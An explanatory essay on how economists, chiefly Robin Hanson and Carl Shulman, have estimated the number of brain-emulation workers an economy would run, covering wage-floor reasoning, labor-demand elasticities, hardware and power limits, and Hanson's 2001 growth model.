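# How many copied minds? Worker population estimates in the economics of brain emulation

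## What a brain emulation is and how its copies can be counted

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Writers also call it an "upload" or an "em". Nobody has built one, but an emulation would be both a worker and a computer file. Since the 1990s, a small group of economists and philosophers has tried to work out how many copies of such a worker an economy would run. Some of their estimates are in the billions and others are in the trillions.

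In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that copying would continue until wages fell to roughly the cost of running one more copy. He returned to the question in articles and a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that grew out of an Oxford workshop, estimated the computing power needed to emulate one brain. It left the economics aside and cited Hanson for it. In November 2008, Hanson's blog post *Emulations Go Foom* described how rival firms might race to build the first emulation. Carl Shulman replied the same day with an argument about how many copies the winner could run at once. His *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) examined how competition would affect the copies.

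As of 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest piece of one mapped down to its synapses (the junctions between brain cells) measures about a cubic millimetre. Work on flies is much further along, but when hobbyists connected a new wiring map of the male fruit fly's nervous system to video games, Patrick Mineault cautioned in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

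### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom describe scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish this from a simulation, which reproduces outward results without the internal chain of causes behind them. A program could imitate a chess master by playing her favourite openings, but an emulation of her would choose its moves because its model neurons had fired more or less as hers would have. It would count as a success if it stayed within the range of things she might have done, even if it didn't match her move for move, since brains are noisy and small disturbances can grow.

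None of this requires a theory of intelligence. Hanson compares it to porting software, that is, moving an old program to a new kind of machine: a programmer can do that without understanding the program, so long as she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behavior of small parts such as cells and synapses. What the builders need, on Sandberg and Bostrom's account, is a database of those parts and their connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes its state from moment to moment. (They do allow that some understanding of the larger system would help, if only to tell which data matter and whether the model works.)

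Three technologies have to be good enough at once.

- **Scanning.** Someone has to record which cell connects to which, and enough about each cell and synapse to tell how it behaves. The likeliest method is to preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under a microscope, which of course destroys the brain. Participants in the Oxford workshop mostly thought the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
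- **Models of brain cells.** For every type of cell, neuroscientists need a mathematical rule for how incoming signals turn into outgoing signals and into changes inside the cell. A perfect scan without these rules would be a wiring diagram of unknown components.
- **Computers.** The hardware must have the memory to hold the whole model, the processing power to run it at a useful speed, and fast enough links between its processors. It must also supply some sort of body and surroundings, real or virtual. Hanson expected an emulation with no connection to the world to go mad.

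The weak point is uncertainty about how much detail an emulation needs. Engineers can reproduce a computer chip's behavior from its logic operations and ignore the underlying electric currents, because the currents don't disturb the logic as long as the chip works properly. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent water lacks it, because predicting the large eddies requires following the small ones. If brains were like turbulence, emulation would probably be infeasible, and the roadmap lists this among its main uncertainties. Hanson is more confident. He argues that brain states are stable against small perturbations, so a good-enough model of the parts must exist, even if it is hard to find. That seems a fair argument that some workable level of detail exists, but it doesn't identify the level. The level greatly affects the size of a copied population, because a model that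 has to track individual proteins needs far more computing per mind than one that tracks only the firing of cells.

The population estimates mostly don't depend on whether an emulation would be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom list several standards of success, one of which is that an emulation can fill a normal human job. They treat this separately from the standard that an emulation has experiences, and they think researchers could meet the job standard without settling any deep dispute in metaphysics. An employer who wants a contract drafted needs an emulation that meets the job standard. Whether that emulation's life can go well or badly is a moral question, and a large one if there are a billion of them, but it doesn't affect the count.

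### Why copying changes the economics of labor

Raising a human worker takes about two decades, and each new worker then has to be trained from the beginning. An emulation made from a skilled adult would skip childhood, and a copy of a trained emulation would skip training too. So the number of workers could grow, as Hanson puts it, as fast as factories could turn out the hardware, provided someone was willing to pay for it.

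*Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) gives rough prices for brain emulations. The first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Employers would train a few emulations intensely and copy the best of them. These prices are order-of-magnitude guesses, but they follow the same pattern as software, where nearly all the cost is in the first unit. Emulations supply labor, and wages make up about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so a cheaper way of making workers would change the price of nearly everything.

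In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divides an emulation's wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running its hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of job. With many copies, the training cost per worker becomes very small. A $10 million course shared by a million copies adds $10 per worker. Apart from the extra payoff, the wage then roughly equals the cost of hardware, energy and cooling.

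Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued in 1798 that when workers earn more than they need to live on, more of their children survive, and the extra workers push wages down until pay is back at subsistence, the lowest level on which a worker can keep going. This described most of human history fairly well, but not the last few centuries, because economies grew faster than populations. The number of emulations could keep up with economic growth, because someone could make another copy within hours whenever a copy can earn more than its hardware costs to rent.

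Shulman describes the result as a cross between a modern software market and Malthusian population growth. He adds that more copies close the gap between wages and running costs from both sides, because they compete for jobs, which lowers wages, and for computers, which raises the rent on them. Subsistence for an emulation means covering that rent and other running costs such as bandwidth. It doesn't have to mean hunger or squalor, since a pleasant virtual room costs very little compared with running the mind inside it.

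### Three limits on the number of copies

The estimates differ mainly in what they suppose would stop the copying.

The simplest calculation takes the hardware that exists and divides it by the hardware one mind needs:

*number of minds at human speed = total computing power ÷ computing power per mind*

Both quantities are usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). To take invented numbers, if the world's computers could do 10²¹ FLOP/s and one mind took 10¹⁵, there would be room for a million minds. An estimator also needs to know what share of the world's computing would go to running minds rather than to other uses. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. If the figure for one brain is too low by a factor of a thousand, the population estimate will be too high by the same factor.

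Shulman used this hardware limit in his 2008 reply to Hanson. He wrote *h* for the hardware available to a project and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, so the project's workforce is *h* × *e*. He thought a government that handed over a large fraction of its country's server farms could run many millions of copies at once. His figure of many millions rests on the premise that an emulation already costs less to run than a highly paid human, and on the large number of servers in large countries. He gave no value for *h* or *e*, so he left open how many copies a given machine could run.

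Under a market limit, owners and investors keep adding copies, and building computers for them, until one more copy earns only its running cost. If *w*(*N*) is the hourly wage when *N* copies are at work and *r* is the hourly running cost of a copy, the population settles where *w*(*N*) = *r*. Finding that point requires knowing the running cost and how fast wages fall as workers are added, but nobody has ever observed how wages respond when the labor supply grows a thousandfold.

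The result is very sensitive to that schedule. Suppose, using invented figures, that a kind of work pays $50 an hour and a copy costs 50 cents an hour to run. Copying then pays until the wage has fallen a hundredfold. If each doubling of the workforce cuts the wage by 20 percent, that takes more than 20 doublings, and the workforce grows about 1.6 million-fold. If each doubling cuts the wage by 30 percent, it takes about 13, and the workforce grows only about 7,700-fold. Two economists could easily disagree by that much about the fall in wages, and their population estimates would then differ by a factor of about 200. The example also holds the running cost steady, which overstates the growth if rents rise as Shulman argues. How quickly wages really fell would depend on whether factories, tools and buildings multiplied along with the workers.

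The market limit also assumes that copying is legal, or that the law against it is weak, and that at least some productive people would agree to live as copies at those wages.

Physics also limits the number of copies, because every computer needs power and turns it into heat that has to be removed. A physical limit is calculated by dividing the available power, cooling or floor space by the amount each mind uses, and the lowest result is the maximum number of minds. The inputs are watts per mind, which depends on the hardware design, and the capacity of the site or the planet. In his essay, Hanson imagines emulations in bodies 7 millimetres tall, each with a brain that draws about 16 watts, and says that billions could live in one high-rise if there were enough power and cooling. A billion of them would draw 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors, and all of it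 would leave the building as heat. The 16-watt figure already assumes nanomechanical computers that no one has made.

The three limits apply over different periods, so the smallest is not always the relevant one. On the day of a breakthrough, the existing stock of computers sets the limit, whatever copies could earn. Over the following months or years, high earnings would pay for new computers, and the stock would grow toward the level the market supports. Power, heat and space constrain the number of copies throughout, but they would matter most after a long run of growth. An estimate of the number of emulations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these situations it describes.

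### Headcount and speed

A count of copies is hard to interpret without knowing how fast they run. Unlike a biological brain, which has one speed, an emulation runs as fast as its hardware allows. Hanson told io9 that running a mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware. He thinks this proportion probably holds from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

Suppose someone owns enough hardware to run one million minds at human speed. The same machines could run 1,000 minds at 1,000 times human speed, or one billion minds at a thousandth of it. The headcount, meaning the number of separate copies, is a million times larger in the second case than in the first. The speed-weighted population, which adds up the copies' speeds relative to a human, is one million in every case. Over a calendar year, each fast mind would live through a thousand years of experience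 and each slow one through less than nine hours, but both groups would total a million years.

A slow copy does fewer calculations per second than a fast one, but its memories and connections take up as much storage. At low enough speeds, storage would cost more than processing, unless the operator kept inactive minds in cheaper storage between steps. An estimate based only on FLOP/s can therefore overstate how many slow minds a machine will hold.

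For most economic purposes, the speed-weighted figure is the useful one because it tracks how much thinking gets done. But workforces with the same speed-weighted total can differ in what they can do. If a problem takes one person fifty years of consecutive thought, a mind at 1,000 times human speed finishes it in about 18 days. A billion slow minds can't match that unless they find a way to divide the problem up. Steering a supertanker, one of Hanson's examples, suits a slow mind because a fast one would spend most of its time waiting for the ship to turn.

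Headcount matters when each individual counts equally, as in voting. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concludes that one vote per emulation would work badly and that votes weighted by speed look feasible, though only with intrusive monitoring. Under one vote per emulation, an owner could turn a million voters into a billion on the same machines by slowing them down and running more copies.

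## Hanson's 1994 essay: copying until wages fall to the cost of running a copy

Robin Hanson worked out the first of these estimates over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate school in economics. He recalled this in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), his debate with the bioethicist James Hughes. The essay, *If Uploads Come First*, appeared in the magazine *Extropy* and contains almost no mathematics. Hanson modeled the idea with growth equations only later.

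Hanson assumes that engineers learn to copy human minds before anyone can program a machine to think as well as a person. The order matters because employers would still need human thinking when copying becomes possible. If programmed machines already did legal work cheaply, nobody would borrow money to copy a lawyer.

### The lawyer and her copy

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, he assumes that the original keeps everything there is only one of, such as her spouse and her job, while the copy starts from scratch. He also assumes that the lawyer doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which he treats mostly as a matter of income. The copy's wages, plus interest on any savings it starts with, have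 to cover some minimum standard of living.

Those savings can be negative. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, a copy can start life in debt for its brain and body, repay the debt, and still be glad to exist. The lender could be the original or an outside investor, and Hanson suggests that the deal might look more like a joint investment than a simple loan. If the hardware costs $20,000 (an invented figure), the copy owes 100 hours of work at $200 an hour but 10,000 hours at $2 an hour, so lenders will become more selective as wages fall.

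Hanson then considers how she would feel about having copies. She would probably like their company but dislike competing with them for work. These feelings and the cost of living together determine the minimum expected income at which she would make a copy. She keeps making copies while lawyers earn more than that and stops when they earn less.

Hanson grants that perhaps most uploads would refuse to reason this way. But those who accept the reasoning will keep copying themselves, and the trade's wage will fall to near the lowest that any capable upload will work for. By then there will be more lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers will have lost their jobs.

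Copying can also lower wages in a trade that no upload has learned. If the trade pays more than an upload's minimum plus the cost of learning it, investors can lend a copy the money to train. Hanson expected uploads to compete with programmers before janitors, because early uploads would have poor bodies or none.

Falling wages also change who the workers are. At each lower wage, some uploads stop copying themselves, and the population grows through those who continue. Investors would speed this up by seeking out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson adds in a footnote that the relevant wage is per product, not per hour. A lawyer who charges $6 an hour and drafts four contracts in that time costs less per contract than one who charges $2 and drafts one, so the process selects for skill as well as low wage demands.

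Hanson doesn't expect copying to lead to the deepest possible poverty. Uploads who copy themselves because they like having copies would multiply for a while and then run short of money. Those too reluctant to copy themselves would also fall behind. The lineages that last would spend on copies, training and even leisure until further spending no longer paid for itself.

### What would stop the growth

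Hanson describes two limits at which the growth could end. It reaches a limit of values if almost no capable, versatile upload thinks it worthwhile to make a copy at the going wage, and a limit of subsistence if uploads can't support themselves on less. He defines subsistence as the point where any further cut in living standards would reduce a worker's output, and so its pay, by so much that it couldn't afford even the lower standard. For example, a lawyer may already be at subsistence if she gets so little rest that her drafting suffers.

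Hanson thought people's values would eventually stop limiting the number of copies. He conceded that few people today who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence pay, but argued that the few who would are the ones whose copies would multiply.

The economy also needs time to absorb new workers, because jobs differ and people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. A fast upload could read a law library in a weekend but would still have to wait for its human co-workers to show it how the office runs. Early on, when most colleagues are human and most machinery suits human speeds, very fast hardware might not be worth its price. These limits slow the growth of the upload population but don't determine its final size.

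Hanson thought governments might forbid uploading or restrict copying, because he expected voters to react badly to wage competition from "machine-people" with strange values.

### From a wage to a number of lawyers

Hanson writes that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the labor niches, but he doesn't derive that figure or give a formula for the size of the upload population. Deriving a figure takes a starting wage, a running cost and a rule for how wages fall as the number of copies grows.

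Suppose that one million lawyers earn $200 an hour, that a copy costs $2 an hour to run, including payments on its hardware, and that at least one capable lawyer is willing to be copied for any wage that covers this cost. Copying then continues until the wage falls a hundredfold, to $2. If the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of lawyers, that number has to rise 10,000-fold, to 10 billion. If the wage is inversely proportional to the number itself, it has to rise only a hundredfold, to 100 million.

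Economists describe such rules by the elasticity of labor demand, which is the percentage change in the number of workers employers want when the wage changes by one percent. It is negative, since employers want fewer workers at higher wages. Writing *e* for its size without the minus sign, and treating it as constant:

*final number of workers = starting number × (starting wage ÷ running cost)ᵉ*

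The square-root rule corresponds to an elasticity of 2 and the inverse-proportion rule to an elasticity of 1. Both assume that employers respond strongly to wage changes. *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand* (Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch, 2014) collected 1,334 estimates from 151 studies of real labor markets. The average was 0.551 and the median 0.420, and about 83 percent lay between 0 and 1.

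| How the wage falls as workers are added | Elasticity | Final number if a copy costs $2 an hour | Final number if a copy costs $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the square root of the number | 2 | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| In inverse proportion to the number | 1 | 100 million | 200 million |
| At the average response in real labor markets | 0.551 | 13 million | 19 million |

Halving the price of hardware multiplies the number of lawyers by at most four, while moving from the second row to the first multiplies it by a hundred. Under the inverse-proportion rule, hardware would have to get a hundred times cheaper, down to 2 cents an hour, for the number of lawyers to reach 10 billion.

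The starting figures also affect the estimate, though less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 864,800 lawyer jobs in 2024, with median pay of $72.67 an hour. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run, the square-root rule gives about 1.1 billion lawyers and the inverse-proportion rule about 31 million.

The bottom row of the table is probably too low for a world of uploads. Most of the estimates that Lichter and colleagues collected hold a firm's output fixed, so they leave out the extra contracts people would want if contracts became nearly free. Employment also responds more to wages in the long run than in the short run, and no study has observed anything like a hundredfold fall in pay. However, the researchers found signs that publication bias exaggerates the response. Judging by the measured figures, cheap copies alone probably wouldn't produce billions of lawyers. Demand for legal work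 would also have to grow a great deal, presumably because the rest of the economy was growing.

### Billions of uploads in one building

The high-rise in the essay comes from a separate calculation about hardware. Hanson assumed that running a brain at ordinary speed takes 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. A human body shrunk about 260-fold, to 7 millimetres tall, could move about 260 times as fast. Its brain would have to run faster by the same factor, which takes 2.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions per second.

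Hanson based his power and size estimates on the engineer Eric Drexler's designs for nanomechanical computers, which use sliding rods about a nanometre wide in place of transistors. Drexler's benchmark machine, which nobody had built, would perform about 10⁹ operations per second on 60 billionths of a watt and fit in a cube 400 nanometres on a side (Freitas 1999, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*). An upload's brain would need 260 million of these machines, drawing 15.6 watts in total, which matches Hanson's figure of about 16.

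The brain would also fit inside the head. The processors take up about 0.017 cubic millimetres, and the memory, at 40 cubic nanometres per bit, takes up another 0.04. A human brain cavity shrunk 260-fold in each dimension holds about 0.08. The essay's numbers are consistent with one another, though they leave little room for cooling pipes.

An upload that runs at 260 times human speed on 16 watts uses about 0.06 watts per human-speed mind, about 1/300 of the roughly 20 watts a biological brain uses. A billion of these uploads would use 16 gigawatts and do as much thinking as 260 billion people.

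Space would not be a problem. A 100-square-metre apartment at this scale occupies about 15 cubic centimetres, so a billion would take up about 15,000 cubic metres, a small fraction of a large office tower. Removing the heat would be much harder. If cooling water left the building 40 degrees warmer than it entered, about 95 tonnes would have to flow through every second, the flow of a fair-sized river. Hanson's proviso about power and cooling is therefore a large one. He noted that the uploads would glow like Tinkerbell in air and might prefer to live underwater.

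He also pointed out that bigger, slower bodies could run much cooler on reversible computers, which save most of the energy that ordinary computers lose at each step. Freitas cites the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible computing might cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, though with a slower clock.

Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum repeated the image, with workers "stuffed into skyscrapers by the billion". The calculation gives a rough idea of how many minds might fit in a building, but it can't be used to estimate how many uploads would find work, because it doesn't take wages into account.

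### Whether a few willing people are enough

Hanson's argument requires only "a few such uploads" in each trade, because their copies can be copied in turn. One lawyer becomes more than 100 million after 27 doublings and more than 10 billion after 34. Starting with a thousand willing lawyers instead of one saves only ten doublings.

The copies also have to be good enough for nearly every job in the trade. Hanson accepts that a large family of copies would think too much alike for some creative work. But he expects the sameness to help in contract law, particularly in building a reputation, because a client who has dealt with one copy knows roughly what to expect from another.

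It is less clear that the copies would stay willing. A woman who agreed to copying when lawyers earned $200 an hour may feel differently at $2, with a loan to repay, and all her copies start out with her temperament. Selection needs differences, either between the original volunteers or between copies as they age, and Hanson relies on both. He suspects that ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough, and he predicts that someone in a family of a million would try hard to be different, as he says identical twins do when they grow up together. This is weak evidence for predicting the values of a whole workforce, although the argument needs only a few exceptions.

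### Whether families of copies could keep wages up

A footnote to the essay defines "a few" as enough uploads that they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high. Elsewhere Hanson takes seriously the possibility that a family might sell its labor well above running cost to recover the cost of training, which, like software, costs a lot once and little per copy. To keep the price up, the family might decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no member could copy herself independently.

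How far this would cut the population depends on demand. Under the square-root rule, a family that controlled the whole trade would make the most money by charging $4 an hour, twice the running cost, and would make 2.5 billion copies instead of 10 billion. Under the inverse-proportion rule, clients spend $200 million an hour on lawyers however many there are, so every additional copy adds cost and no revenue. The family would want as few copies as possible, perhaps no more than the million lawyers there were at the start. If demand responded to price as little as most measured estimates indicate, the family would gain even more from limiting copies. A trade controlled by one family could end up with a hundredth of the copies that competition would produce, or fewer.

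Shulman argued in 2008 that a family of copies could hold together as a cartel. He was writing in the comments under *Emulations Go Foom*, part of Hanson's long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said copying was an easy way to build a cartel, because a project could pick a few people who share an ideology, and their copies would all start with the same aims. Managers could test copies for loyalty and regularly replace them from an old saved state before their values drifted. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that he didn't expect early copies to be cooperative enough to support strong cartels. Shulman answered that the copies would know they had to keep the cartel going for a time to prevent ruinous competition.

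Shulman took this further in his 2010 paper, suggesting that a group of copies with stable shared values could refrain from excess reproduction without help from the courts. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that copies doing different jobs adapt to those jobs and become less alike, and that constantly resetting them to a single version would erase what they had learned. He allowed that copies from the same intensive training would coordinate a bit better than other workers, but saw no reason to expect much more on larger scales.

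Loyalty within a family of copies may not be enough to keep its wages above running cost. Even a perfectly disciplined family loses its higher price if a second family can train for the same work, or if a thief steals one member. Hanson warned in the essay that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit ones. It seems likely that wages would be somewhat above running cost wherever training is expensive and rivals are few, and close to running cost elsewhere.

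### Whether a ban would hold

Hanson argues that a ban in one country would only delay the change, because without a world government or strong international agreements another country would go ahead. Even under a world government, people might use cryptography to hide copying. Delay would also have drawbacks. Because computers would keep improving, the first uploads would be cheaper and faster, the transition would be more sudden, and the early families would have a bigger lead over everyone else.

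Hanson would rather governments tax uploads and give the money to people who lose out, though he noted that this takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. He thought most people who never uploaded could lose their wages and still get richer if they had enough investments. The economist Bryan Caplan almost completely agreed with him on this point in Econlib (2011), writing that the machines would earn only their subsistence and humans would live well on the land and capital they owned. This argument does not cover people who own neither.

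Hughes wanted stronger measures, including limits on copying, and he pressed Hanson on why minimum wages and labor laws wouldn't work for uploads as they do for people. Hanson answered that any rule that raised upload wages a lot would do so by preventing most uploads from existing. He also thought people would cheat. Suppose a copy costs $1 a year to run, the legal minimum wage is $100 a year, and an upload named John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. If he obeys the law, he pays $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies will complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, but he thought enforcement should be made better and cheaper, as automatic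 cameras do with speeding.

How easily John Smith could hide his employees depends on how much power their hardware uses. At the essay's 0.06 watts per mind, 10,000 employees running at human speed would draw about 600 watts, less than an electric kettle, and inspectors would not notice. If each mind needed a kilowatt, he would have to conceal a 10-megawatt data center. Bans therefore look much weaker with the hardware Hanson assumed in 1994 than with hardware that uses far more power.

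Hanson guessed that regulation could raise upload wages to at most ten times their unregulated level. He offered this as a reason to expect low wages whatever governments do. But a tenfold increase in wages would greatly reduce the population estimate. If the law held the lawyers' wage at $20 an hour instead of $2, the number of copies would stop growing at 100 million instead of 10 billion under the square-root rule, and at 10 million instead of 100 million under the inverse-proportion rule.

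## Hanson's growth model: the machine population as an investment

The 1994 essay describes where copying would stop, but not how fast the number of workers would grow before then. Hanson took up that question with the standard tools of growth economics. He announced the result on a mailing list on 30 September 1998, under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The version people now read, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, came later and is usually cited as Hanson (2001).

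Hanson treats uploads and other intelligent machines alike, because his equations depend only on whether a machine can replace a human worker. In his model, such machines are possible from the start but too expensive, and they spread once computers are cheap enough.

### Buying workers or buying computers

The simplest version of the model has one equation for everything the economy produces in a year:

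*Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Mᶜ*

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labor, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so if labor grows by 1 percent, output grows by *a* percent. Hanson sets *a* at 0.25, *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.02. They add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs raises output by only about 70 percent.

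Labor is the sum of human and machine workers, *L* = *H* + *U*, and each machine worker adds as much labor as one human. *U* is therefore closer to a speed-weighted population than to a headcount.

A unit of hardware has the same price, *P*, whether it becomes an ordinary computer or a machine worker, so investors buy whichever earns more. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which in this model is *aY*/*L*. While computers are expensive and rare, ordinary ones earn more than a worker would, and nobody buys machine workers. Human wages rise, because output grows faster than the human population. But as computers get cheaper, investors buy more of them and each one earns less, until its earnings fall to the human wage. From then on investors buy both ordinary computers and machine workers. If workers earned more than computers, investors would buy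 workers until the two earned the same.

What a computer has to earn depends on its price in a slightly unexpected way. The owner gives up the interest the money could have earned, and also loses value every year because new computers keep getting cheaper. With *I* for the interest rate and *d* for the rate at which computer prices fall:

*wage of a worker = earnings of a computer = (I + d) × P*

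If prices halve every two years, *d* is about 35 percent a year. At 5 percent interest, a $10,000 computer has to earn about $4,000 a year, of which only $500 is interest. As long as *I* and *d* stay constant, the wage is a fixed fraction of the computer's price, so it halves whenever the price halves. The wage of any human who does the same work also halves.

The growth model leaves out the cost of power and upkeep, so wages keep falling for as long as computers keep getting cheaper, whereas in the 1994 essay they stop at the running cost. Hanson notes that wages in the model might well drop below what a human needs to live on. As in the essay, human incomes could still rise if people kept their share of the economy's capital.

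Joe Jenkins, a member of the mailing list, asked why the machines had to be slaves. Hanson (1998) replied that he had not assumed they were. An investor has to recover the money from the machine's wages whether or not it is a slave. Jenkins also doubted that people would cope with seeing thousands of copies of themselves, and Hanson answered that the first step was to work out what would happen without political intervention.

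### From 4.3 percent growth to 45 percent

To get the growth rate of output, add up the growth rates of the inputs, each multiplied by its exponent:

*output growth = technology growth + a × labor growth + b × growth of other capital + c × growth of computers*

With a steady interest rate, other capital grows as fast as output. Spending on computers also grows as fast as output, but each computer costs less every year, so their number grows faster, at the rate of output growth plus *d*. Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, that the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years. As long as all workers are human, solving the equation gives:

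*(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.043*

That is growth of 4.3 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years. Once investors can buy workers, labor grows the way computers do, at output growth plus *d*, and the exponents of labor and computers combine:

*(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45*

Growth is now 45 percent a year and the doubling time is 18 months. These rates compound continuously, so the economy would grow by about 57 percent over a calendar year. Cheaper computers used to help with only 2 percent of production and now help with 27 percent, which makes the fraction's numerator five times larger. The denominator shrinks by half because extra output now buys extra workers, who produce still more output.

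Hanson calls his inputs conservative, and he was also being cautious when he chose a model in which technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. In 1998 he wrote to a reader, Doug Bailey, that he wanted "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications".

The doubling time is still sensitive to the exponents. If they are all a fifth larger, and technology growth is lower to keep the economy's starting growth rate the same, the doubling time with machine workers drops below six months.

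### How fast the number of machine workers grows

In this model, total wages are always the same share of output. If total wages grow by 45 percent a year while the wage per worker falls by 35 percent, the number of workers has to grow at the sum of the two rates, about 80 percent a year. With continuous compounding, the number of workers doubles every ten and a half months, or grows 2.2-fold every year.

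At that rate, one million machine workers would become about 2.9 billion in ten years. Output would rise 90-fold and the wage would fall to one thirty-second of its starting level, which together give the roughly 2,900-fold increase in workers (90 × 32). With the larger exponents, the same million would become more than 100 trillion. Raising three uncertain numbers by a fifth therefore multiplies the ten-year population more than 40,000-fold, which is a good reason not to treat any single figure from this model as a forecast.

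The example also simplifies the start. The 80 percent growth rate applies to all labor, humans included, and describes the machines alone only when they greatly outnumber people. In a world with four billion human workers, under the equations, investors would add four billion machine workers in the first ten and a half months, and the machine population would be near one million only briefly.

The wage schedule behind these results is close to the square-root rule that produced the estimate of ten billion lawyers. Each 1 percent fall in computer prices adds about 2.2 percent to the number of workers, roughly four times the average response that Lichter and colleagues found in real labor markets. A hundredfold fall in prices would multiply the workforce about 22,000-fold, even with no other improvement in technology. The response is this strong because investors also build the factories, roads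 and tools that the new workers need. If that other capital stayed fixed, each 1 percent fall in prices would add only about 1.4 percent, and a hundredfold fall would multiply the workforce about 550-fold.

### Human jobs, gradual automation and learning by doing

In one of several variations Hanson tries, customers insist on a human for some services, perhaps for the status of being waited on by a real person. If labor that only humans can supply keeps an exponent of 0.05 instead of falling to zero, the economy doubles in 27 months instead of 18. The machine workforce then doubles in a little under 13 months, and one million machines grow to about 715 million in ten years, a quarter of the earlier figure. This small change matters much more to people than to the machine population, because human wages now rise along with output when no machine competes for the remaining jobs.

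Another version of the model replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. Hanson ranks all jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers, and computers first take over the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. At the border between human and computer jobs, a human earns more than a computer by exactly the factor by which the human is better. Suppose this factor is three times as high three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. For computers to go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent, output per person must then rise ninefold relative to a computer's earnings. One factor of three comes from the greater human advantage, and the other from the shrinking range of jobs in which humans still earn wages. Falling computer prices provide a factor of four in four years, and 22 percent annual growth in output per person provides the rest. If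 output per person grew by only 2 percent a year, the same shift would take about six years.

Gradual automation doesn't slow the growth of the machine population, which still equals output growth plus the fall in computer earnings, plus a bit more for the new jobs. But it does affect human wages. They eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if there is a limit to how much better humans are at any job, but could keep rising if there is always some job at which people have a large enough advantage. Hanson gets much the same results when he separates hardware from software, whose price falls more slowly.

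Hanson added the most dramatic version of the model after the exchange with Bailey. In this version, technology improves as people gain experience in production, and computers get cheaper as the world gains experience with computers. (One line of the paper ties the price of computers to experience with output in general, but the paper's final equation and figures fit only if the experience is with computers.) Hanson picks the strength of these effects so that the economy again doubles every 16 years. He then shifts a small amount of human work to machines, lowering labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, and the doubling time falls to 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and accelerates without limit, because more computers make computers cheaper, which leads to more computers.

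*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that in more recent models of AI and growth, a change of one hundredth in a single exponent separates ordinary growth from an explosion, and nobody can measure such exponents that precisely. Diminishing returns set in just below the critical value, while output goes to infinity just above it. This objection is strong against the learning-by-doing version. It has less force against the 45 percent result, which already assumes diminishing returns and in which growth is fast because computers keep getting cheaper.

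### Building and paying for the workers

In the model, new capital appears as soon as somebody pays for it. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of industry statistics from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. The model's machine workforce would grow more than fivefold in that time. Investors who expected this growth could order ahead, so construction time would delay the start of the growth more than it would lower the eventual growth rate.

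Some evidence suggests that hardware supply can grow this fast, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth of Hanson's machine workers. But the world economy grew by about 3 percent, so buyers had to spend a rising share of income on chips, which can't go on for long. In Hanson's model, a constant share of income funds the growth in machine workers, and income itself grows enormously.

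Hanson doesn't work through how the economy would pay for this growth. At 5 percent interest, his equations imply a stock of factories and other ordinary capital worth ten years of output. Making that stock grow by 45 percent a year would cost four and a half times everything the economy produces. The investment would become affordable only at interest rates above roughly 33 percent, since at 33 percent it would use all output and leave nothing to consume. Computers must earn more when interest is higher, so wages would also rise once, by about 70 percent, but falling computer prices would undo that rise in a year and a half. None of this changes the long-run rate of 80 percent. But Hanson compares steady growth before and after machine workers, and the economy would need some time to get from one to the other.

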